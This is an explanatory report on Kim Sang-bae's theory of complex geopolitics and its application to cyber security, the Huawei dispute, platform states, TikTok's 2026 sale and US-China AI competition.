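# Kim Sang-bae's concept of complex geopolitics and its use on technology, platforms and AI

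## Who Kim Sang-bae is and which ideas he builds on

Kim Sang-bae (김상배) is a South Korean political scientist who studies how digital technology shifts power between states. His approach, which he calls complex geopolitics (복합지정학), analyzes a single rivalry using classical, critical and non-territorial geopolitics together. Most of the ideas it combines predate him and come from Europe and the United States, and some are hard to reconcile with one another.

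### From computer standards to the US-China contest

Kim took his first two degrees at Seoul National University and his doctorate at Indiana University in 2000, and he has been a professor at Seoul National since 2003. English-language profiles such as The Cipher Brief's spell his name Sangbae Kim. According to the career summary in his lecture slides *변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래* (2024) ("Changing International Politics and the Future of Digital Hegemony"), he was president of the Korean Association of International Studies in 2022 and in 2023 became president of two more specialised scholarly associations, one for cyber security studies and one for the study of information and world politics. Earlier he worked at the Korea Information Society Development Institute, which advises on telecommunications policy.

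His first book on the slides' list, *Standards Competition in the Information Age* (2007), stays close to the subject of his doctorate, the contest between the United States and Japan for technological supremacy. The term "Wintelism" in its subtitle combines Windows and Intel. Microsoft and Intel controlled the specifications that other companies had to build to, so they did not have to build the best computer. Kim treats the pair as a symbol of structural power in the industry. In *Information Revolution and Power Transformation* (2010) and *Arachne's International Politics* (2014), whose title refers to the weaver in Greek myth who becomes a spider, he extended his interest in networks to world politics in general.

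*Virtual Spears and Mesh Shields* (2018) is about cyber security. The title plays on an old story about a merchant who boasts that his spear pierces every shield and that his shield stops every spear. Kim (2023) explains in *The Evolution of Cyber Security* that, in the online version, the attacker's spear is invisible and the defender's shield is a net full of holes. *US-China Digital Hegemonic Competition* (2022) followed, with the subtitle "Complex Geopolitics of Technology-Security-Power". In an essay for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), Kim writes that the network idea assumed a cooperative, globalising world, but that recent politics looks more like a zero-sum contest between closed camps.

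English-language writing on this subject also uses "techno-geopolitics", another term that comes from authors other than Kim. Pak Nung Wong's book *Techno-Geopolitics* (2021) covers 5G networks, the regulation of TikTok and WeChat, and Chinese espionage cases from US government files. Kim's nearest Korean term is 디지털 지정학, "digital geopolitics". In a 2022 article for *Trade & Security*, a journal of South Korea's strategic-goods agency, he defines it as geopolitical competition over digital technology. The literal Korean equivalent of Wong's title, 기술지정학, does not appear in that article or in Kim's lecture slides from 2022 and 2024.

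### Classical geopolitics

Classical geopolitics is the study of how territory, location and material resources shape the power of states. In *Meta-Geopolitics*, Al-Rodhan lists the fixed features it considers, including topography, climate, natural resources and strategic chokepoints. The Swedish political scientist Rudolf Kjellén coined the word "geopolitics" in 1899, but the best-known classical thinkers were scholars who also advised their own governments. Chi and Flint (2009) give a short history of them in *The Rediscovery of Geopolitics and Critical Reconstruction*. Halford Mackinder, an Oxford geographer and member of the British parliament, argued that whoever ruled Eastern Europe would command the Eurasian "heartland", and through it the world. He feared that Germany would expand by rail into Russia. In the United States, Alfred Mahan stressed sea power. Nicholas Spykman explained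 that such thinkers trusted geography above everything else because it stays the same when political leaders change.

Taiwan is a good modern case because it lies across a strait from China and makes many of the world's most advanced chips. In December 2022, Kim counted only three companies that could make processors at 7 nanometres or below (a label for how fine the circuitry is): TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. China accounted for about 45 per cent of world demand for chips and spent more on importing them than on crude oil. A classical analyst needs little more than this to conclude that whoever controls the strait has leverage over everyone who needs the chips. The chips are scarce and come from a handful of factories, and several of the best are on an island that a navy can cut off. The same logic appears in the debate over "Chip 4", Washington's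 2022 proposal to link the chip industries of the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Kim reports that some observers thought one purpose was to stop Taiwan from drifting towards China.

Karl Haushofer, a Munich geographer, used classical geopolitics to argue for German "living space", and after 1945 academic geographers largely dropped the subject to escape the association. Henry Kissinger later revived the word as a more polite term for great-power politics. Classical geopolitics also has a poor record as a science. Mackinder, for example, put the Americas on the outer rim of his world map and badly underrated the United States. Even so, Lee Seung-ook's *In the Age of Polycrisis* (2024) finds that the classical approach still dominates geopolitical research in South Korea, the audience Kim mostly writes for.

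### Critical geopolitics and its critics

Critical geopolitics is the study of how leaders and experts construct threats and spaces through language. Its central figure is the Irish geographer Gearóid Ó Tuathail, who also publishes as Gerard Toal and wrote *Critical Geopolitics* (1996). Toal (2021), in *Una reflexión sobre las críticas a la Geopolítica Crítica*, traces the approach to the early 1980s, when a dispute over nuclear missiles in Europe had sharpened the Cold War. He wanted to know how most people could still go about their day as if the danger were normal.

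His answer, which he developed alongside the geographers Simon Dalby and John Agnew, is that nobody describes the earth neutrally. People with interests decide which places are presented as dangerous, and once that picture is familiar, certain policies look like common sense. Chi and Flint give examples from the Reagan years. The 1988 US National Security Strategy warned that a hostile power in control of the Eurasian heartland would threaten America's most basic security, which closely repeats Mackinder's argument. Maps of the period showed the Soviet Union as a vast red mass on the Mercator projection, which enlarges land near the poles. Ó Tuathail also pointed to the people who stood to gain, an "iron triangle" of arms manufacturers, members of Congress and senior defence officials, with think tanks supplying arguments. The geographer Klaus Dodds objected to Spykman's point about mountains,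 arguing that a mountain becomes strategic only when somebody decides to call it strategic.

A critical analyst studying Taiwan would accept that the chip factories exist, but would focus on who started calling them a chokepoint and which subsidies, export bans and alliances followed from that label.

Some of the sharpest objections came from people who shared most of the approach's politics. Lorraine Dowler and Joanne Sharp, two feminist geographers, argued that its supposedly universal vocabulary came from white Western academics. Other feminists noticed that critical scholars talked about everyday life but kept analysing presidents and other official figures. They wanted the analysis to include the human body, because a grand strategy that sounds abstract in a speech means flight, deportation or death for some people. Chi and Flint accept much of this, but they say women's exclusion from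 imperial exploration reveals little about geopolitics in particular, because society at the time excluded women from public life generally.

The economic objection bears more directly on technology. Neil Smith, a radical geographer, complained that critical geopolitics had too readily adopted postmodern methods of reading texts and had neglected economics. In his view, its scholars noted that the classical authors were white men but did not ask about their class. A fight over semiconductors is hard to explain with a theory that covers so little about investment, markets and profit. Dowler and Sharp also objected that taking official stories apart does not supply an alternative.

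Toal concedes that early critical geopolitics was a set of aspirations more than a worked-out system, and says that it never saw itself as giving "advice to the prince". Kim adopts its practice of asking how leaders create threats by the way they talk, but departs from it by publishing in a government agency's journal and ending his articles with strategy for South Korea. His borrowing leaves open whether a method that grew out of distrust of statecraft can be used to serve a state.

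### Why the internet troubled both traditions

In 1994, Agnew called the weakness in classical thinking the "territorial trap". He meant that social scientists assume, without noticing, that a state has exclusive power inside its borders, that domestic and foreign politics are separate, and that each society fits inside one state.

These assumptions only partly fit an attack that began on 7 July 2009. It knocked out 23 websites, including those of South Korea's presidential office, the Korean portal Naver and the US Treasury, by flooding them with more requests than they could handle. According to Kim's 2022 lecture slides, *사이버 안보의 진화* ("The Evolution of Cyber Security"), the attack involved some 270,000 hijacked PCs and 435 servers in 61 countries. South Korea's intelligence service traced it to an internet address that North Korea's communications ministry had used. In a sense this was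 the North against the South, as it would appear on a classical map, but no force crossed the land border and the attack was carried out with other people's computers.

Data and companies cause the same difficulty. A message between two people in Seoul may pass through a server that is under another country's law and uses equipment from a third. South Korean chip makers have invested heavily in both the United States and China, or plan to, so they do not belong neatly to either side. Kim argues more generally in his *Trade & Security* article that technology security now runs through cyberspace, which has no fixed geography, and that beneath it transnational capital moves for reasons that are not geopolitical.

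Geography still matters to digital technology because servers, cables and chip plants have physical locations, and governments can seize, tax or bomb them. Kim therefore keeps classical geopolitics and objects only to going back to it alone.

Critical geopolitics copes better with porous borders because it never relied much on borders. It has more trouble with code, since malicious software does damage whatever anyone says about it. Toal reviews the criticism that the approach has an underdeveloped idea of material things and neglects non-human agency. This hardly matters for analyzing Reagan's rhetoric but is a serious problem for analyzing a computer worm.

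### Securitisation, emergence and software as an actor

Kim fills these gaps with three ideas from outside geopolitics.

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others of the Copenhagen School developed the idea, which shifts attention from the danger to the act of declaring it. When someone with authority makes the claim and an audience accepts it, steps that would normally need long argument become possible. Kim's examples include Chinese-made civilian drones, which a US agency labelled a potential threat, and the dating app Grindr, which the US government ordered its Chinese owner to sell after national-security officials started to worry about who could see its users' data.

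Kim holds that objective threats exist and that subjective judgement can enlarge them. Strict proof of cause and effect is often impossible to obtain for cyber attacks, so accounts of who carried them out are unusually influential.

Emergence is a term from complexity theory for large patterns that arise from many small interactions. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver brakes a little, and together they bring traffic to a standstill that nobody planned. Kim sees the same process in security. His most everyday example is South Korea's shortage of urea solution, an additive that many diesel engines need. Nobody paid it much attention until the supply failed and it became a matter of national security. Kim calls dangers that grow this way emerging security (신흥안보). He stresses that a supply problem becomes a national security issue only under certain conditions.

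Under securitisation, though, urea solution becomes a security issue because officials treat it as one, whereas under emergence it becomes one because enough small failures have piled up. Both can be true of the same event. But an analyst who can draw on either explanation can account for almost any outcome, and so needs to say in each case which one explains it.

Finally, Kim borrows from actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour and his colleagues developed. The theory counts anything that affects what others do as an actor, whether or not it has intentions. A speed bump is an actor, for example, because it slows drivers much as a police officer would. In his slides, Kim applies the label "non-human actor" to computer viruses, hijacked PCs, ransomware and Stuxnet, the worm that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010. In his 2023 essay, he goes further and credits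 such programs with "their own agency".

That is probably a stronger claim than Kim needs, since people wrote Stuxnet and chose its target. The modest version is sound. A self-copying program can reach machines its makers never picked, and, as Kim notes, an attack can come back on the attacker like a boomerang. An account that covers only governments and their aims leaves this out. But it is also a mistake to make too much of the software, because states already hide behind private hackers and could use a program's supposed "agency" in the same way.

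## How complex geopolitics is defined, and how it explains cyber security

Kim gives his plainest definition of complex geopolitics in the January 2023 essay on cyber security. He writes that analysts need classical geopolitics, but that cyber security is so complicated that they must also combine perspectives from beyond geopolitics. Kim's English text uses "complex" for both 복합 ("compound") and 복잡 ("complicated"), so it describes cyberspace as having "a complex and complex network structure". The name "complex geopolitics" refers mainly to the method of combining several perspectives on one rivalry.

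Kim does not list the classical, critical and non-territorial strands in the essay or in his lecture slides from 2022 and 2024, so readers have to infer them from how he handles his cases. The subtitle of his 2022 book lists technology, security and power, which are subjects to study rather than ways of studying them.

He also uses the term in two senses. In the 2024 slides, Kim treats it as a method when he writes that the US-China contest calls for complex geopolitics instead of the geopolitics of the past. Elsewhere in the same slides, "(complex) geopolitics" is the final stage of emerging security, reached once small problems have become linked to other issues. The second sense makes a factual claim that could be false in a given case, since plenty of computer crime never becomes a quarrel between states.

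A fourth strand, 비지정학 ("non-geopolitics"), would cover cooperation and global governance. Kim does not use the word in the essay or in either set of slides, but he does discuss the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping to limit cyber attacks, a United Nations working group on rules for cyberspace, and South Korea's consultations with some 20 countries. He is not very hopeful about these efforts. He writes that attacks do not stop because two leaders promise to stop them, and that the Western and non-Western camps disagree even on whether the existing law of war applies online. Because cooperation appears in these texts mostly as another area where states compete, leaving out a fourth strand omits little of Kim's argument.

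Some South Korean researchers use only one strand of geopolitical theory. Kim Dong-hyun and colleagues (2022), in *림랜드 이론으로 본 사이버공간 통제방안* ("Controlling Cyberspace in the Light of Rimland Theory"), take Nicholas Spykman's idea that the coastal fringe of Eurasia is the key to world power and apply it to computer networks. They argue that physical and digital space now form one system, so one theory should cover both, and they use Spykman's to propose defences against North Korean attacks. Their approach is simpler than Kim Sang-bae's, but he thinks geography alone cannot explain several features of cyber attacks.

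### Attackers, stories and states

In the essay, Kim makes four main points about these features. The sorting by strand below is this report's interpretation, not Kim's.

Kim begins with the advantage that attackers have on the internet, which has too many gaps for a defender to close. In classical geopolitics, seas and mountain ranges help the defender, and a poor country surrounded by richer ones is usually weak. Online, the connections between systems matter instead, and these are the subject of non-territorial geopolitics. This helps to explain how an attack in March 2013, which investigators blamed on North Korea, could cripple South Korean broadcasters and banks. According to the November 2022 slides, the attackers went through 49 relay points in South Korea and abroad.

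Kim's material on Ukraine suggests that this advantage is limited. He notes that attackers flooded Ukrainian sites with traffic just before Russia's invasion in February 2022, but apparently did no great damage. Getting into a network or briefly blocking it may be easy even when it is hard to achieve anything of military value by doing so.

Kim also argues that malicious software and private hackers act alongside governments. In the slides he sorts attacks by aim (physical destruction, disruption or theft) and by attacker (a state, a group or an individual), but he warns in the essay that these categories now overlap. What looks like an ordinary crime can become a dispute between states. In Ukraine, volunteers joined an "IT Army", and SpaceX and Microsoft helped the defence. Kim extends the discussion to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, which an enemy could hack and use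 against the side that deployed them. As their software grows larger and more complex, these weapons may also malfunction without being attacked, in which case a classical analyst would find no hostile state behind the failure.

This is non-territorial geopolitics again, but Kim still gives states a role. South Koreans traditionally call the United States, China, Japan and Russia the "four surrounding powers" (주변4강). In *사이버 안보의 주변4망(網)과 한국* ("Four Neighbouring Network-States and South Korea in Cyber Security"), Kim (2017) changes one syllable to call them the "four surrounding networks" (주변4망). He argues that South Korea has to understand the pattern of relations among the four as well as what each can do alone. A network diagram can show who is well placed to cut off or connect others, but Kim needs the other strands to explain why a government would want to.

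When it is hard to prove who carried out an attack, there is room for what Kim calls "storytelling", which critical geopolitics studies. His slides show how such a story builds up. South Korean police blamed the North for an attack in March 2011 because its method matched that of the July 2009 attack. After the attack of March 2013, a joint team of civilian, government and military experts again pointed to similarities with 2009, and after another attack that June the team found the same method as in March. Investigators often had suspicious internet addresses as well, so they were doing more than telling a story. Still, each finding relied on earlier ones, so a mistake about 2009 would have carried into later findings.

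The words a government uses to describe a cyber attack can also affect its response. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, which had made a film about assassinating Kim Jong-un. Two days later Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" and promised a proportional response, and the US imposed economic sanctions in January. If he had called it an act of war, he would have found it harder to stop at sanctions.

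That same month, hackers who claimed to oppose nuclear power leaked documents from the company that runs South Korea's reactors and threatened to destroy the plants unless they shut down by Christmas Day. The deadline passed without incident. Kim treats the case mainly as psychological warfare, and critical geopolitics can explain how the threat had effects without any damage to a reactor. It is less useful for explaining how the hackers got in. They had emailed staff a malicious file under the names of retired employees, and the file exploited a flaw in a Korean word-processing format.

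Kim's last point is that governments, which used to hide behind private hackers, now act more openly. He connects this with the general return of geopolitics, and classical geopolitics explains it best. His examples include Russian attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, all neighbours that Moscow once ruled, and "Left of Launch", an American programme to disrupt North Korean missiles before or just after they took off. In these cases, states used computer code to pursue old territorial disputes. Geography would lead most people to suspect Russia of attacking Estonia but could not prove it, so even the most classical cases again raise the problem of establishing who was responsible.

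The English version of the essay is unreliable on this point. In the Korean, states come out from behind the scenes to attack directly, but in one English sentence they attack "from behind the scenes". Both versions also date an attempt to disrupt an American presidential election to the late 2000s. The slides correct this to the second half of 2020.

### The Huawei dispute

All three strands help explain the dispute over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. American officials feared that its 5G equipment might contain a back door, a hidden way into a system, through which data could leak to China. Ivan Danilin dates Washington's first systematic sanctions on Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE to 2019 in *米中テック戦争* ("The US-China Tech War"), a chapter for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In Kim's view, worry about cyber security combined in these years with an American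 wish to slow China's technological catch-up.

A classical analyst would start with the alliances and the bans. The United States restricted Huawei's equipment at home and pressed its partners in Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to do the same. Japan, Germany and France joined them, in what the slides call "Five Eyes+3". (The essay has "5G+" at what is probably the same point, and its English version refers to "5G+ wires" because the Korean word 전선 can mean either a battle front or an electric wire.) By the end of February 2019 the coalition was showing signs of division, though it tended to reunite during the crises over Hong Kong and Covid-19. In August 2020 the United States promoted a "Clean Network" to keep Chinese companies away from sensitive data, and a month later China responded with a global initiative on data security.

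Such rivalry has many precedents. In *Huawei Meets History*, Doshi and McGuiness (2021) look back to the electric telegraph of the 1840s and find that great-power politics and telecommunications have almost always been linked. They reject the hope of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, that his country could decide about Huawei without politics. In Seoul, Park Ji-young's *미중 기술패권경쟁의 의미* ("The Meaning of the US-China Contest for Technological Hegemony", 2020) also treated the dispute as a struggle for power. The United States had said it would restrict Huawei's supply of chips made with American technology, and China had threatened sanctions on American companies such as Qualcomm. Park expected force to matter more than rules until a new international order was established.

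Alliances are less useful for explaining why many countries accepted Huawei's 5G against American wishes. *Foreign Aid and Technological Dependence*, an article in the *Korean Journal of International Studies* (2025), traces their choice to Chinese aid for telecoms projects. The aid brought Chinese devices, software and infrastructure, and the recipients came to depend on them. A government in that position may choose Huawei without having any quarrel with Washington, because new equipment has to work with the network it already has.

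Non-territorial geopolitics covers this kind of dependence, which the United States has also used. Farrell and Newman describe in *Weaponized Globalization* how Washington could restrict Huawei's access to the American technology and suppliers that had helped it become one of the world's great companies. China then sped up its own chip programme so that nobody could do this to its companies again. The United States' power came much more from American companies' position in the supply network than from the country's geographic location.

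Data is the other reason Kim thinks the older geopolitics is not enough. During the US-Japan technology contest, Americans worried about Japanese semiconductors in their own missiles. Kim argues that Huawei raises a problem beyond this kind of technology security, because the danger now concerns data in a network. Unlike a chip in a missile, a 5G base station handles other people's messages for years after it is sold. If it has a back door, those messages can leave the country without any physical goods for customs to stop.

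Banning Chinese equipment does not necessarily solve the problem. Kim links Huawei to the wider danger of attacks through suppliers. His best-known example is SolarWinds, an American company whose monitoring software many governments and businesses used. Hackers whom he links to Russia exploited a weakness in that software in 2019 and 2020. A SolarWinds customer that had avoided every Chinese supplier would still have been exposed. A supplier's nationality helps in judging risk, but in a network it is a poor substitute for checking the code.

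None of this shows that Huawei's equipment contained a back door. Kim calls the matter a "controversy" and says that the United States used securitisation to connect cyber security with import and export controls. A critical analyst would examine how a possible flaw became a reason for bans. The timing gives this approach some support, because the alliance against Huawei came together during the Hong Kong and Covid-19 crises, though neither provided evidence about the code in a base station. A classical analyst could reply that governments learned from both crises how Beijing behaves and had reason to trust its companies less afterwards, so the timing alone doesn't show which analyst is right.

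A critical analyst can also examine the language of American experts. *Digital Entanglement* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns about China's digital presence in South Korea. It describes control of communication networks as "preserving free and open societies" when liberal democracies have it, and as a route to oppression when authoritarian governments do. This framing makes the danger depend on who owns the network before anyone has examined the equipment, although there are good reasons to trust some governments more than others.

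The fear did have some basis in Chinese sources, however. Doshi, de La Bruyère and colleagues (2021), in *China as a "Cyber Great Power"*, compared what Chinese officials and companies told foreigners with what they told each other. Abroad they spoke of open markets and asked for equal treatment for Huawei. At home, Chinese discussion suggested that commercial telecoms networks could be used to project power. In their handout, Doshi and colleagues add that Xi was calling other people's control of core technology China's greatest hidden danger years before Donald Trump's sanctions on Huawei. So Beijing was securitising foreign equipment while urging foreigners to buy its own. This evidence of how Chinese leaders thought makes the American worry more reasonable, but it does not show that there was a back door.

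### Whether a threat can be both real and constructed

One objection to using all three strands on a single dispute is that classical and critical geopolitics start from conflicting assumptions. Classical geopolitics takes threats as given and asks how to meet them, while critical geopolitics treats them as something that people construct. Chi and Flint explain that critical scholars also dispute that classical geopolitics is politically neutral. If these scholars are right, a classical account of Huawei is part of what needs explaining, so an analyst cannot treat it as a neutral base and add a critical layer.

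The best reply in the essay is Kim's view that judgement can enlarge a threat that also exists objectively. (In the English version the judgements themselves "can become a greater threat", which is a different claim.) Kim's view lets an analyst ask separately what a piece of code or equipment can do and how much officials have played up the threat from it. He does something like this with Chinese hacking in the slides. He describes American talk of a "Chinese hacker threat" as securitisation on one slide, and lists the 2015 hacking of the US government's personnel office on the next. The threat can be both securitised and real, since the records were stolen regardless of how politicians used the theft.

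The reply works well for cases like that one, where investigators can examine the damage, but less well for Huawei, because the two sides dispute the objective part and much of what outsiders hear about it comes from governments with a stake in the answer. Kim would need a way to estimate a threat without relying on the officials describing it, and neither the essay nor the slides provide one. He also has to give up the view that no neutral description of a threat is possible, though he can keep the critical habit of asking who gains from calling something a threat.

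He could also apply the habit more evenly. His examples of securitisation involve various governments, companies and products, but the American government is always the one doing the securitising. On North Korean attacks on the South, he lists the official grounds for blame but does not ask who in Seoul benefits from the alarm. Ko and Jung, in *Cyber Securitization and Comprehensive Response of Cyber Threats*, come closer to asking. They accept that North Korea makes a security-led response hard for the South to avoid, but warn that taking it too far can leave individuals and society less secure.

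## How Kim applies the concept to platforms and AI

Platforms are services that other people use to trade, talk or publish. While hackers gain power from the gaps in a network, platform companies gain it by keeping the network running. In his December 2023 article for SPRi, Kim explains how this power draws states into competition. He extends much of the argument to AI in his December 2024 lecture.

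### From platform power to the platform state

A platform company sets the rules for how its users deal with each other, such as what they may post and whose posts appear first. Kim calls the resulting influence platform power (플랫폼 권력). It resembles the hold that Microsoft and Intel once had over computer makers, which he studied early in his career. Platform power grows through network effects, in which each new user makes the service more useful to the others. People who dislike the rules often stay because the people they want to reach are there.

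A platform company can be based in one country and have users around the world. If a private firm in Silicon Valley or Shenzhen blocks a keyword or bans a group of users, the decision takes effect worldwide. Kim argues that this erodes power based on territory. American and Chinese giants absorb other countries' platform markets, and those countries' governments end up in disputes with companies based abroad.

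Kim thinks the interests of governments and platform companies have closely merged, and that much research in economics and business overlooks this by treating regulators and platform monopolists as opponents. After the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic, governments rescued failing companies, propped up demand and took a more direct part in markets. Platform companies want help abroad, privileged access to data and customers at home, and protection from punitive regulation, so they increasingly do what their government asks. The government in turn gains influence in places where it has no jurisdiction. Kim calls this complex of a state and its large platform companies, which depend on each other, a platform state (플랫폼 국가).

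Most of the theory here comes from Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler's *The US–China rivalry and the emergence of state platform capitalism* (2022). They argue that platforms concentrated business power in the US and China just as states began directing their economies more actively, and that both governments can now use the platforms for their own ends. Kim credits them for the term "state platform capitalism" and cites them for several claims about power across borders. In a later book, *State Platform Capitalism* (2025), they describe the growth of interventionist states and private platform giants as increasingly symbiotic. Kim's main contribution is to apply the idea of a platform to world politics in general and to ask what it means for a country like South Korea.

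Kim finds different versions of the platform state in the United States and China. The US government regulates its large platform companies fairly loosely and leaves much of the financing to private venture capital, but it increasingly intervenes on their behalf in foreign markets. The Chinese government regulates its companies strictly at home. Abroad, they follow a commercial strategy supported by state-backed finance and public-private partnerships. China also shut out American platforms early on, which gave its own companies a protected market to grow in. Kim attributes the differences to state institutions, the companies themselves, and their links with domestic and global finance, but he doesn't say which matters most.

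Kim uses the term platform geopolitics (플랫폼 지정학) for competition between two platform states. These states restrict cross-border data flows, issue central bank digital currencies and regulate social media, including each other's. They compete to profit from the platform economy, to spread their rules and ideas through it, and to gain leverage from its data and infrastructure. Kim also counts China's Belt and Road programme, which finances infrastructure abroad, and the American Indo-Pacific strategy as platform geopolitics. He describes the American strategy as an attempt to build a platform of shared values and rules on which allies can develop their own political and security "applications".

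The comparison is loose, because an app written for an iPhone will not run on an Android phone, but Italy belonged to both NATO and the Belt and Road Initiative for several years.

### TikTok before and after the sale

TikTok, the video app from the Chinese company ByteDance, is one of Kim's main examples. In 2023 he attributed its success with young people worldwide to very short videos that depend little on language, and to good automatic translation and recommendations. The US government was objecting to the app over data security and platform ethics. In the 2024 lecture he lists the American law against TikTok among the regulations on AI products, and he considers recommendation algorithms central to the competition between content platforms.

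Donald Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in 2020. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban the app unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration negotiated, and the sale closed on 22 January 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together took 45 per cent of a new joint venture. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors took almost a third, and ByteDance kept nearly 20 per cent. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts thought it earned from advertising in a year.

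Besides its shares, ByteDance kept ownership of the intellectual property underlying the recommendation algorithm, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis relayed by Legis1. The joint venture licenses the algorithm and retrains it on American users' data, with Oracle checking compliance. Before the sale, Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* described notices telling some American staff that they would work for a separate company under ByteDance. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, thought the arrangement looked much like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

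Some of this fits the idea of a platform state well. ByteDance could not settle the sale with its customers or even its buyers. The White House and the Chinese government worked out the deal in principle, and Trump later thanked Xi Jinping for helping with its approval. The American side fits less well, because the state was pursuing two policies at once. Trump spent a year delaying a law that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld, and he says TikTok helped him win an election. Kim's model treats a government and its companies as a single complex, so it explains little about disagreements inside the government.

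Critical geopolitics is more useful for explaining what happened next, when officials stopped defining TikTok as a security threat. In July 2026 the Justice Department (2026) advised the White House that a ban on TikTok on federal employees' government devices no longer covered the app's new version. *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer* (2026) reported in August that the White House budget office had then withdrawn the 2023 directive behind the ban. China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) quoted experts who concluded that the earlier restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics.

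China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, and it is only partly right. The Justice Department did rely on majority American ownership, but it also said that the joint venture had revised the algorithm and the cyber security programme to protect government information. If so, the software had changed too. Outsiders have had little chance to check this. In a letter to the joint venture's president in May, the American senator Markey (2026) complained that the company had disclosed little about its safeguards. Markey had earlier called the 2024 law rushed and shortsighted, but he considered the security risk real.

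### A partial return to classical geopolitics

In the SPRi article, Kim describes platforms that hold their members more closely in one camp than the networks in his earlier work did, and that are less open to outsiders and less compatible with them. He writes about spheres of influence, digital empires and a possible "new cold war". He also warns of a "splinternet", an internet divided between alliances, and points to separate supply chains, rules that keep data inside a country and conflicting systems of censorship.

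This takes Kim some way back towards classical geopolitics. In his account, two great powers compete, one side's gain is largely the other's loss, and companies line up behind their governments. He now makes little use of critical geopolitics beyond remarking that the Huawei dispute put a geopolitical "frame" on platform competition. Lee Seung-ook wants South Korean research to go beyond state-centred strategy and examine how geopolitical conflict disrupts people's daily lives, so he would probably find the platform state a disappointing answer.

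In Kim's account, however, the United States and China each want to draw other countries into their sphere through infrastructure, logistics and data, without having to govern them. They are not fighting over land, and neither is trying to become self-sufficient. *The new frontline*, which Rolf and Schindler wrote with Alami and DiCarlo, similarly argues that the rivalry is over control of global networks, including chip supply chains, electric vehicle production and payment systems. The TikTok venture would be hard to assign to either bloc, since it has American managers, an Abu Dhabi investor, a Chinese minority owner and an algorithm licensed from Beijing.

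Network effects also work against closed camps. If a platform is worth more when more people use it, every barrier between the camps deprives the companies on both sides of some users and some power. Kim begins his argument with network effects and ends it with a divided internet, but he does not work out which force is stronger. A government that cared only about its companies' reach would want as few barriers as possible. One that builds barriers must value something else more, such as keeping its rival out, which is a classical geopolitical motive.

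### The three dimensions of AI rivalry

Kim expects AI to dominate the next stage of this competition. In the lecture he argues that, besides building the best systems, a country would need to lead in standards and ecosystems, shape the rules and the way people talk about security, and come out ahead in diplomacy and war that use AI. He groups these aims into three dimensions: technology and platforms, regulation and norms, and diplomacy and arms.

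Kim compares China's national AI plan of 2017 with the American AI Initiative of 2019, and China's strength in quantity with America's in quality. He thinks the United States has benefited from openness, because an open ecosystem draws in developers from other countries and keeps Americans at its centre. Sanctions, including limits on China's access to AI chips, are meant to stop China from catching up. But China had been learning inside the American-led ecosystem, and Kim argues that sanctions give it a reason to build its own. He calls this the backfire effect of containment.

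Kim classes OpenAI and Google as closed, because they keep their models to themselves, and Meta and China's Alibaba as open, because they let others build on theirs. So an American and a Chinese company are on the same side of one of the industry's main divides, which a theory of national blocs would not predict.

The second dimension covers rules. Kim's examples include the dispute over Chinese companies that make facial recognition software, American restrictions on Chinese language models and China's restrictions on ChatGPT. He also mentions "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have its own AI, and suspects that governments promote it partly to build a domestic industry. The United States, China and the European Union justify their policies on different grounds, including social safety, economic security, regime stability, military security and human security. Kim argues that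 these differences set off a competition over AI norms and ethics, and that conflicting interests underlie it.

Kim does not say in the slides which interests lie behind which rule. One obvious possibility is that the EU favors strict rules because it has no platform companies on the scale of the American and Chinese giants, so the rules burden its own industry less. Looking for such motives is useful, but it cannot settle whether a rule is good. A government might demand safety tests to slow down a foreign competitor, and the tests might still find a dangerous fault.

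Kim sees the United States and China each choosing diplomatic forums that suit them. He says the United States was slow to join the Global Partnership on AI, an international group founded in June 2020, and did so to counter China. Washington has since raised AI in small groups of partners such as the G7 and the Quad, which links it with Japan, India and Australia. Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations and the BRICS group of emerging economies, and it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The military side includes drones, systems that combine data from a whole battlefield, and deepfakes meant to confuse an enemy population. Kim asks whether AI could shape the international order as nuclear weapons have.

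The lecture does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. It lists "post-human" technology security as a concern without explaining it, and warns about killer robots only as weapons. Kim came closer in his January 2023 essay, where he imagined autonomous cyber weapons fighting AI-based defences with no humans present. The summary of Kim and Shin Seung-hyu's 2026 article on digital statecraft again presents AI mainly as a field of US-China competition in which states need to build up their capabilities. These texts do not show that Kim dismisses the danger of losing control, but that danger would be awkward for the lecture's framework because a system that nobody controls threatens the country that built it as well as its rivals.

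### How AI becomes a geopolitical issue

Kim describes the AI contest as still emerging, and he applies his idea of emerging security to it in three steps. The first is 양질전화, "quantity turning into quality": incidents multiply until together they amount to a different kind of problem. They then become linked to other issues. In the last step states contest them, and the problem has become geopolitical. (He uses the same Korean phrase in the lecture to ask whether China can turn its large volume of research into better research, which has nothing to do with incidents.)

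Kim does not apply all three steps to an AI case, but deepfakes could serve as an example. A single fake video of a politician is a matter for the police or a court, but thousands of them before an election make voters doubt real recordings too. If investigators trace some to a foreign government, the problem becomes linked to election interference and then to defence policy, and officials who had not dealt with video software before start to discuss sanctions.

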